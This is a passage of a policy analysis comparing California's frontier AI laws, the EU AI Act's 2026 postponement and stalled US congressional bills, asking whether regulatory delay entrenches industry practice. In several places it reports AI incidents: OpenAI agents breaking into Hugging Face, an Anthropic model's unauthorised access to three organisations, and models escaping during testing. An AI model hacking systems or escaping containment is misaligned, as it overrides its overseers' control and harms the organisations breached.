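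However, the incidents can't explain everything, because SB 813 and AB 1405 had been before the legislature since early 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei also called for binding rules a month before the attack, though his reasons had more to do with what AI could do than with California's laws.

The executive order's content is better evidence that the earlier steps mattered. Two of its four proposed changes would amend duties that SB 53 created, and three would give work to the organisations that SB 813 lets the state certify. The 2026 experts also reported faster, in 61 days compared with almost nine months for the 2025 experts. One 2026 adviser, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had reviewed a draft of the earlier report. A state with no existing law would have had to decide who counts as a frontier developer and which office should receive reports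 before proposing improvements.

The federal government is a rough comparison. It faced the same incidents without a frontier AI law to amend, and it produced the one-page voluntary accord. But President Trump opposes such laws and Newsom was competing with him for attention, so politics could explain much of the difference. A better test will be whether states that have never passed an AI safety law now produce equally specific proposals.

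The incidents probably explain when Newsom acted and why the proposals are so strict, but he could propose precise changes within weeks because of the earlier steps. SB 1047 never took effect, yet it may have helped more than SB 53 did, because both houses had already approved its text on shutdowns and audits. SB 53 had produced only limited policy feedback after less than a year in force.

California's experience gives much less support to the claim that delay entrenches existing practices. The governor vetoed a bill requiring a kill switch in 2024 but was asking for one in 2026, and OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later wanted it strengthened. Waiting exposed people to two years of risk without outside audits, but it seems to have made strict rules easier to propose. It is not yet clear whether they are also easier to pass, because the companies have not had to respond to detailed bills and the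 federal government is trying to override such state laws.

Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. AB 1 would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies may spend on AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using new models for research. SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

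Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed anything like SB 27 because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He still sees that danger, but now thinks going without such a law is riskier.

A California bill normally takes effect in the January after it passes, though legislators can make it take effect at once with a two-thirds majority. Without such a vote, audits required by a law passed in 2027 would start in 2028 at the earliest, two years later than under SB 1047.

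## The European Union's AI Act and its postponement

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, when no American state had a frontier AI law. The Act covers far more than frontier models. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the Act's largest set of duties by 16 months, six days before they were due to start. It also banned a kind of AI product that the original law had not mentioned.

### Rules for uses, then rules for models

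The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most other software alone. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, but one that recommends films is not. A large language model didn't fit this scheme because it can do both jobs, and its developer may never learn which one a customer uses it for.

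Some governments had asked for clauses on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT's success persuaded lawmakers to cover the models themselves, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct.

Under the final law, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

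The 2021 proposal is a good example of a rule written before lawmakers knew what it would need to cover, since within two years it had no suitable category for the most important AI product in the world. But it was still a draft, so correcting it took only some extra negotiation. Lawmakers also made the new part easy to revise, as Collingridge would have advised. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that outside experts drafted.

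Other early guesses stayed in the law. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that runs investment conferences, points out that the Act treated chatbots outside the high-risk areas as lower risk, and that these chatbots are now among the most controversial AI products.

### Who wanted the delay

The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The table shows the original timetable, as the law firm CMS (2026) and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL describe it, alongside the new dates.

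| Rule | Start date under the 2024 law | Start date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
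| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | 2 December 2026 |

Industry had asked for more. In July 2025 the heads of 46 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. They wrote that complex rules endangered both European AI developers and other industries' ability to use AI at the scale global competition required, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked "excessive" European regulation that February.

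The Commission rejected a general postponement that month, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties and giving generative systems already on the market more time to start marking their output, but it left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

Lawmakers gave different reasons from the executives. In the recitals (the explanatory opening) of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they blamed late technical standards and national governments that had been slow to set up authorities. The duties for high-risk systems are broad. For instance, a system must be accurate, and people must be able to oversee it. Standards set out how a company can show that its product meets such a duty. Without them, a small firm has to rely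 on its own guess or pay for a lawyer's. In the recitals, lawmakers described the resulting burden as "heavier than expected".

Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay from the start. According to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, 43 associations asked the Commission in July 2025 not to reopen the Act. Pingen reports that the EU's data protection authorities acknowledged the practical problems but warned that postponement could weaken fundamental rights. In April 2026, a group of 41 organisations and experts complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" the Commission was supposed to make.

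These groups had little support in the European Parliament, which approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 31 of the 57 opponents belonged to the Left group, while most Greens voted in favour. Most of the abstentions came from three groups on the right.

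The two members who steered the amendment through the European Parliament described it differently. In the Parliament's press release *AI Act*, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The Irish liberal Michael McNamara said the amendment extended some deadlines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The delay will also have an effect after it ends, because a company already selling a high-risk system when the duties begin can go on selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The Act sets a final deadline only for systems meant for public authorities. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market indefinitely without complying, although under the original date it would have had to comply from its first day. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not protect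 many of them for long. But it gives companies a reason to launch before the duties begin and then avoid significant design changes, and it is the clearest way this delay makes existing practice harder to change.

### A ban added along the way

The Commission's November proposal did not mention nudification, the use of AI to make sexual or nude images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, caused an international scandal by producing such images on request. Parliament included a ban in the position it adopted in March by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and governments accepted the ban in a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban directly to the Grok scandal.

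The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that produce such images, or sexual images of children, as a foreseeable and repeatable result because they lack reasonable safeguards. It does not stop developers from building models technically capable of making the images. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

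Eleven months is fast for the EU, and much of the speed came from having a law already in place. The Act already had a list of banned practices, penalties for violating them, and authorities to enforce them, so lawmakers only had to add two entries and define them. An amendment that could include the ban was also already under negotiation. Without the Act, lawmakers would have had to start by arguing over who should enforce the ban. The scandal was the focusing event, and the 2024 law let politicians act on it before public attention moved on.

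The amendment also extended the law by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. But it loosened several rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, only take steps to support that understanding. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get equivalent safety rules under a separate law.

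### What the AI Office has done

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office has over developers of general-purpose models, each stronger than the last. The office can demand information, evaluate a model directly (if necessary with access to its source code), and require changes, which in extreme cases include taking the model off the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

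In May, Christoph urged the AI Office to question every signatory of the code of practice soon after gaining its powers, before gaps in compliance could "harden into accepted practice". The office acted similarly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

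Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office also contacted the two companies about that summer's hacking incidents, which were OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. Unlike voluntary promises, the law allowed the office to follow up with a formal request.

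Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The likely problem is that its duties mostly apply to products on the market, and it exempts research and testing before release. SB 53 also missed the Hugging Face attack. Both sets of legislators had considered loss of control, but neither wrote rules that clearly covered its first serious example. This is strong evidence for the sceptics' claim that early rules miss their target, though the EU at least had an office that could start asking questions while the Act's coverage was still disputed.

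Demanding information is the mildest of the three powers, and the only one the office is publicly known to have used. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Carrying out that threat would be difficult. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. McNamara told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might also treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

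### Costs at home and influence abroad

The evidence on compliance costs is weak. The FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported delayed launches, and a third said they had removed features to comply with rules. But the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, probably its most expensive part, have not started, and Britain is outside the EU. Firms also have an interest in reporting high costs.

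The institute's figures on confusion are more informative. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, but nearly a third of European AI start-ups in one study thought their systems did, and 40% were unsure. Lawmakers have since partly acknowledged the problem by narrowing the definition of a "safety component", because the old wording risked classing too many products as high-risk.

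The EU also hoped for influence abroad. Its 2016 data protection law, the GDPR, had produced a "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies and governments adopt European rules. Many multinational firms found it easier to apply GDPR-style standards everywhere than to follow different privacy rules in each country, as The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* explains.

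Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will put an invisible watermark in text from future Claude models to comply with the Act, and that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. People outside Europe can also read the summaries, and they will benefit from the watermark if Anthropic uses it worldwide.

The effect among ordinary companies is small. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 firms. Only 13% of the firms had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those mentioned the Act, and 47% of the firms that mentioned it were headquartered outside the EU. Multiplying these shares gives about 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe, so the Act may bind them anyway, and citing a law takes less effort than changing a product.

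Few governments have followed the EU's lead. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, identifies Peru as the exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also finds the effect less apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media. Postponement may weaken it further. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing far-reaching rules and then delaying them damages the EU's credibility, and that other countries may go ahead with different approaches.

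### Foundation, backlash or ordinary correction?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on time, even though they were added late, for a technology that few lawmakers understood. The duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, were delayed, although the Commission had planned them since 2021. This suggests that writing rules too early was not the main problem, since the model duties should then have failed first. The difference was mostly practical. The model rules apply to a small number of developers, under one central office and a code that experts wrote in less than a year. The high-risk rules cover far more companies and needed detailed standards and authorities in 27 countries. Passing the law a few years later would probably not have helped, because standards bodies and governments had little reason to do this work until a law required it.

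This supports the view that the postponement was an ordinary correction. It was also quick, with the amendment coming into force just over eight months after it was proposed. By comparison, the EU needed 27 years after its 2001 law on genetically modified crops to bring separate rules for gene-edited plants into effect. Companies and regulators now have fixed dates to work towards.

Missing standards can't fully explain the amendment, though, because it also relaxed the duty on staff training, which had applied since February 2025. The Commission reversed its position on postponement within five months, after pressure from industry and Washington. Amnesty International and eight other groups say the deal emboldens lobbyists and makes it normal to reopen laws protecting fundamental rights. They have a good point about incentives. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 did worse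 than one that bet on a delay, and both will take this into account as December 2027 approaches.

But a backlash strong enough to undo the law would probably have reached the rules on frontier models, where the richest companies had the most at stake. The executives asked for a pause on those rules and didn't get one. The rules have also given the EU something to build on, since officials could question more than 30 developers within weeks of a frightening summer without passing new legislation. Enforcement capacity is limited while the office has 36 evaluators and its power over models in testing remains in dispute.

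If the delay was a correction, the high-risk duties should start in December 2027 once the standards are ready, but if lobbying was the main cause, companies will ask for another postponement even when the standards are ready.

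## The United States Congress: years without a frontier AI law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union had an AI law to enforce and California had one to amend, but the United States Congress had only bills. Congress held its first big hearing on the new chatbots in May 2023, and by December 2026 it had not passed a law on frontier AI. If delay entrenches existing practices, strict laws should have become harder to propose and pass in those years, as the companies grew.

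### From the first hearing to the stalled bills

Senators worried about delay from the beginning. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, published as *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to do better on AI. The scientist Gary Marcus told the senators that bad early decisions about social media had "got locked in". OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some level of capability. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for risky uses to rules for the technology itself, and thought there was still time to write them. Senator Richard Durbin said the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down.

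That September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models, but Congress never voted on it. In October, President Biden issued an executive order. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute, a testing office that Biden's Commerce Department had set up at about the time of the order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

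In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium. By the time of the vote, according to Insurance Journal (2025), the Senate's version would only have denied a new $500 million fund to states that regulated AI, but Senator Maria Cantwell argued that it put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

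The Senate's 99-1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws makes the fight look more one-sided than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, negotiated a compromise, withdrew it and then voted with the majority, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal those laws.

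Serious federal bills arrived in 2026. In June, days after Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft law. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability helped persuade Trahan. On 23 July they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill waiting in committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for extra language on keeping AI systems contained.

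Public alarm peaked in September without producing a law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews. The Senate did pass two other Warner bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

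In November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the 19th (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Senator Adam Schiff then introduced the MONITOR Act. The table's details on these three proposals come mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers the June draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers the Senate draft.

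| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Main federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Discourages or blocks state AI rules for ten years | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years | An early version of the FRONTIER Act's rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides fewer state laws than the draft | Published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports for the largest developers |
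| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care; power to block unsafe models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on the pace of development |
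| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Government approval before release |

Google and OpenAI both wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. The newest bills would not do that, and they are stricter than earlier ones, even though the industry is far richer than it was in 2025. This is the opposite of what one would expect if delay made governance harder, at least in what legislators are willing to propose.

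### What grew in the meantime

The industry Congress would have to regulate is many times larger than it was at the first hearing. The figures below come from company announcements and press reports of the time.

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's value | About $4 billion (May) | $380 billion (February) | Merely large |
| Anthropic's revenue, as a yearly rate | About $0.1 billion (December) | $14 billion (February) | Merely large |
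| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million (November) | 900 million (February) | Costly |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, mostly on data centres | About $150 billion | About $650 billion planned | Costly |
| Largest election fund set up by AI investors | None | $125 million raised by the start of the year | Costly |
| Best open-weight models | Meta's Llama 2, well behind GPT-4 | Chinese models some months behind the best American ones | Impossible |

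A company's value and revenue can fall, however large they are, and a richer company can more easily afford to comply with a law. An audit costing $5 million would have cost Anthropic about 5% of its yearly revenue at the end of 2023, but about 0.04% in February 2026. The company's stock market listing in November may make its value matter more politically, since people whose pension funds hold its shares now lose money if a law hurts the company.

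Data centres are expensive to abandon, but most of the bills would not close any. Congress can require a company to report incidents however many data centres it has. The investment is a serious obstacle only to laws that would halt the industry or slow it a lot, because lenders and builders are counting on growth. Similarly, taking a chatbot away from hundreds of millions of people would be very unpopular, but testing the next version before its release would hardly affect them.

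Open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are released, because anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and keep a copy. A law can only stop an American company from publishing its next model. In the earlier worked example, these releases add to the share of harm that delay makes unavoidable, by an amount that depends on how dangerous the released models are. Congress is responsible for only part of that addition, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where an American law would not have applied.

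The growth in political spending may matter most. In August 2025, investors set up an election fund called Leading the Future to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its early backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. OpenAI's own federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent on the 2026 midterms.

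### Callander's race

Steven Callander's chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) explains how an industry's growth could put it beyond regulation even without physical obstacles. Callander presents his four-step model without equations.

1. People learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, so knowledge grows only as fast as the industry does.
2. Growth also gives the industry political power. How much it gains depends on how many voters work in or around the industry, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it can spend, and whether its supporters live where they can affect elections.
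3. Politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, so a policymaker who wants to regulate in the public interest gets weaker each year.
4. By the time the policymaker knows which rules are best, the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

Gans treats people's ability to give up a harmful technology as fixed from the start, whereas in Callander's model their chance of giving it up shrinks as the industry grows.

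Suppose, for illustration, that Congress would know enough to write a good law once the industry's revenue reached $100 billion a year, but the industry could block any law once its revenue reached $80 billion. The industry could then block a law before Congress knew enough to write a good one. Slowing the industry down would not help, because it would postpone both dates. But if companies had to disclose more, Congress might know enough by $60 billion, and could act before revenue reached $80 billion. This is a better argument for early disclosure laws than the hope that one law naturally leads to another.

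Callander's remedies would make it harder for the industry to turn its size into political power. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI early, preferably a new one, which the industry would find harder to capture. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so opponents would then struggle to weaken the agency, but supporters also need 60 votes to create it. His other remedy is to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with many jobs and a popular message.

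Callander also predicts a second kind of lock-in. The first companies in the market gain political influence before others do, and can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Newcomers then copy that technology because a different approach might not meet the standards. When a technology becomes established because people have learned to use it well, they at least benefit from that experience, but Callander sees no such benefit when it becomes established through lobbying.

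### Has the industry become too strong?

The industry has gained money and customers since 2023, but public concern has also grown, and campaigners have organised. On 16 September, ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published a letter to Senate leaders. Its signatories, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, demanded that the government set binding safety standards and leave states free to go further. On the same day, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a similar appeal from members of the House.

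The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so AI money now funds both sides of some campaigns. Callander considers such a split the best case, because companies that lobby against each other are less able to overwhelm Congress and may reveal what they know about the technology.

Several leading companies now ask for binding rules. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The same day, Amodei published his ideas for legislation, which had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would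 make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

General requests like these are weak evidence that the companies accept regulation, though. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. Brockman co-wrote the November proposal and was also an early backer of Leading the Future. Support for a particular bill with specific penalties and dates would be much better evidence.

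### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies want rules because rules would protect them from competition. VandeHei and Allen report that he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators. Sacks says the plan "does not work at all" for the many small, customised models that businesses are starting to use.

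Callander's model gives this charge some support because it predicts that early leaders will lobby for standards that suit them. If Sacks is right, the November requests are evidence of entrenchment, not against it.

One reply is that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially open-weight ones, as VandeHei and Allen note. This explains why a government might want to cover small models, but it doesn't reduce the cost for small firms. A better reply is that a legislature can exempt small developers from most duties, as California did in SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's requirements also depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and one Republican sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it covers only a handful of companies. A waiting period before using new models for research would also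 burden the leading laboratories most.

Sacks's suspicion fits Anthropic's leaked draft bill better than it fits Amodei's essay. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after the backlash.

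Hashim's objection also applies to the idea that any early law is better than none. Congress's failure to agree left the states free to act, whereas a weak federal law passed in 2025 that overrode state rules could have prevented SB 53 from taking effect. Early federal tobacco rules similarly overrode stronger state ones.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in competing with China. Amodei cites the same rivalry in rejecting a complete pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants Congress to pass strict laws, while the moratorium's supporters wanted to stop the states from passing any.

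They can disagree because the argument depends on how long a rule delays AI development. Incident reports and audits take staff and money but hardly delay a model. By Lifland's estimates, Amodei's waiting period would delay advanced AI by several months, which could erase much of the American lead if Chinese companies did not also slow down. A long halt by the United States alone would probably end that lead.

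So the China argument is strong against a unilateral halt, debatable against speed limits and weak against most of the FRONTIER Act. It also depends on arriving first being safe, because a country gains little from being first to build a system that the company behind it can't control. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety, and he welcomes a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

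### Too early in 2025, too late in 2026?

On the day of the 99 to 1 vote, Anton Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He opposed the moratorium and supported transparency rules, but could not say what a comprehensive law should contain. He pointed to the EU's AI Act, which its drafters had to keep adjusting as the technology changed. He also doubted laws that would take effect only once AI passed some test, because a vague test would leave companies guessing, a precise one would tempt them to cheat, and politicians would get little credit for a law that did nothing at first.

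Seventeen months later, the worry is that Congress has waited too long. Waiting brought real but limited knowledge. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before companies use them internally, and would let CAISI limit how fast the models' capabilities grow. Senators barely touched on these subjects at the 2023 hearing, where they asked more about jobs and false answers. But the Blumenthal–Hawley framework already included licensing in 2023, so Congress did not need three more years to come up with the MONITOR Act.

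Leicht himself warned that the signs might become clear only when it was too late to act on them. If so, legislators may never have both enough knowledge and enough time. It would then make more sense to give an agency broad powers early and let it work out the details, which is roughly how the SAFE AI Act is designed.

Hashim and colleagues consider the act's timetable its main weakness, because most of its duties would start only 18 months after it passed. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027. If the next Congress passed the act at the end of June 2027, most of the duties would begin at the end of 2028, a year after the date by which Coxon warned that things could be out of control. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already think their companies' most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release.

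But only some parts of the bill would come too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law. The other duties would still be useful if the most dangerous systems arrived after 2028, and nobody knows when they will. Congress could shorten the 18 months, but the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready. CAISI already tests models, which gives it a head start. Congress would have saved more time by giving it money and legal powers in 2023, even if the technical rules had come later.

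It may also be too late politically to pass a frontier AI law. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor and would need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The 60-vote rule predates ChatGPT and the veto threat came with a change of president, so neither is a direct result of the industry's growth. The industry's donations may help keep the White House opposed, though. In 2023 the president was willing to regulate, but Congress waited and missed that chance.
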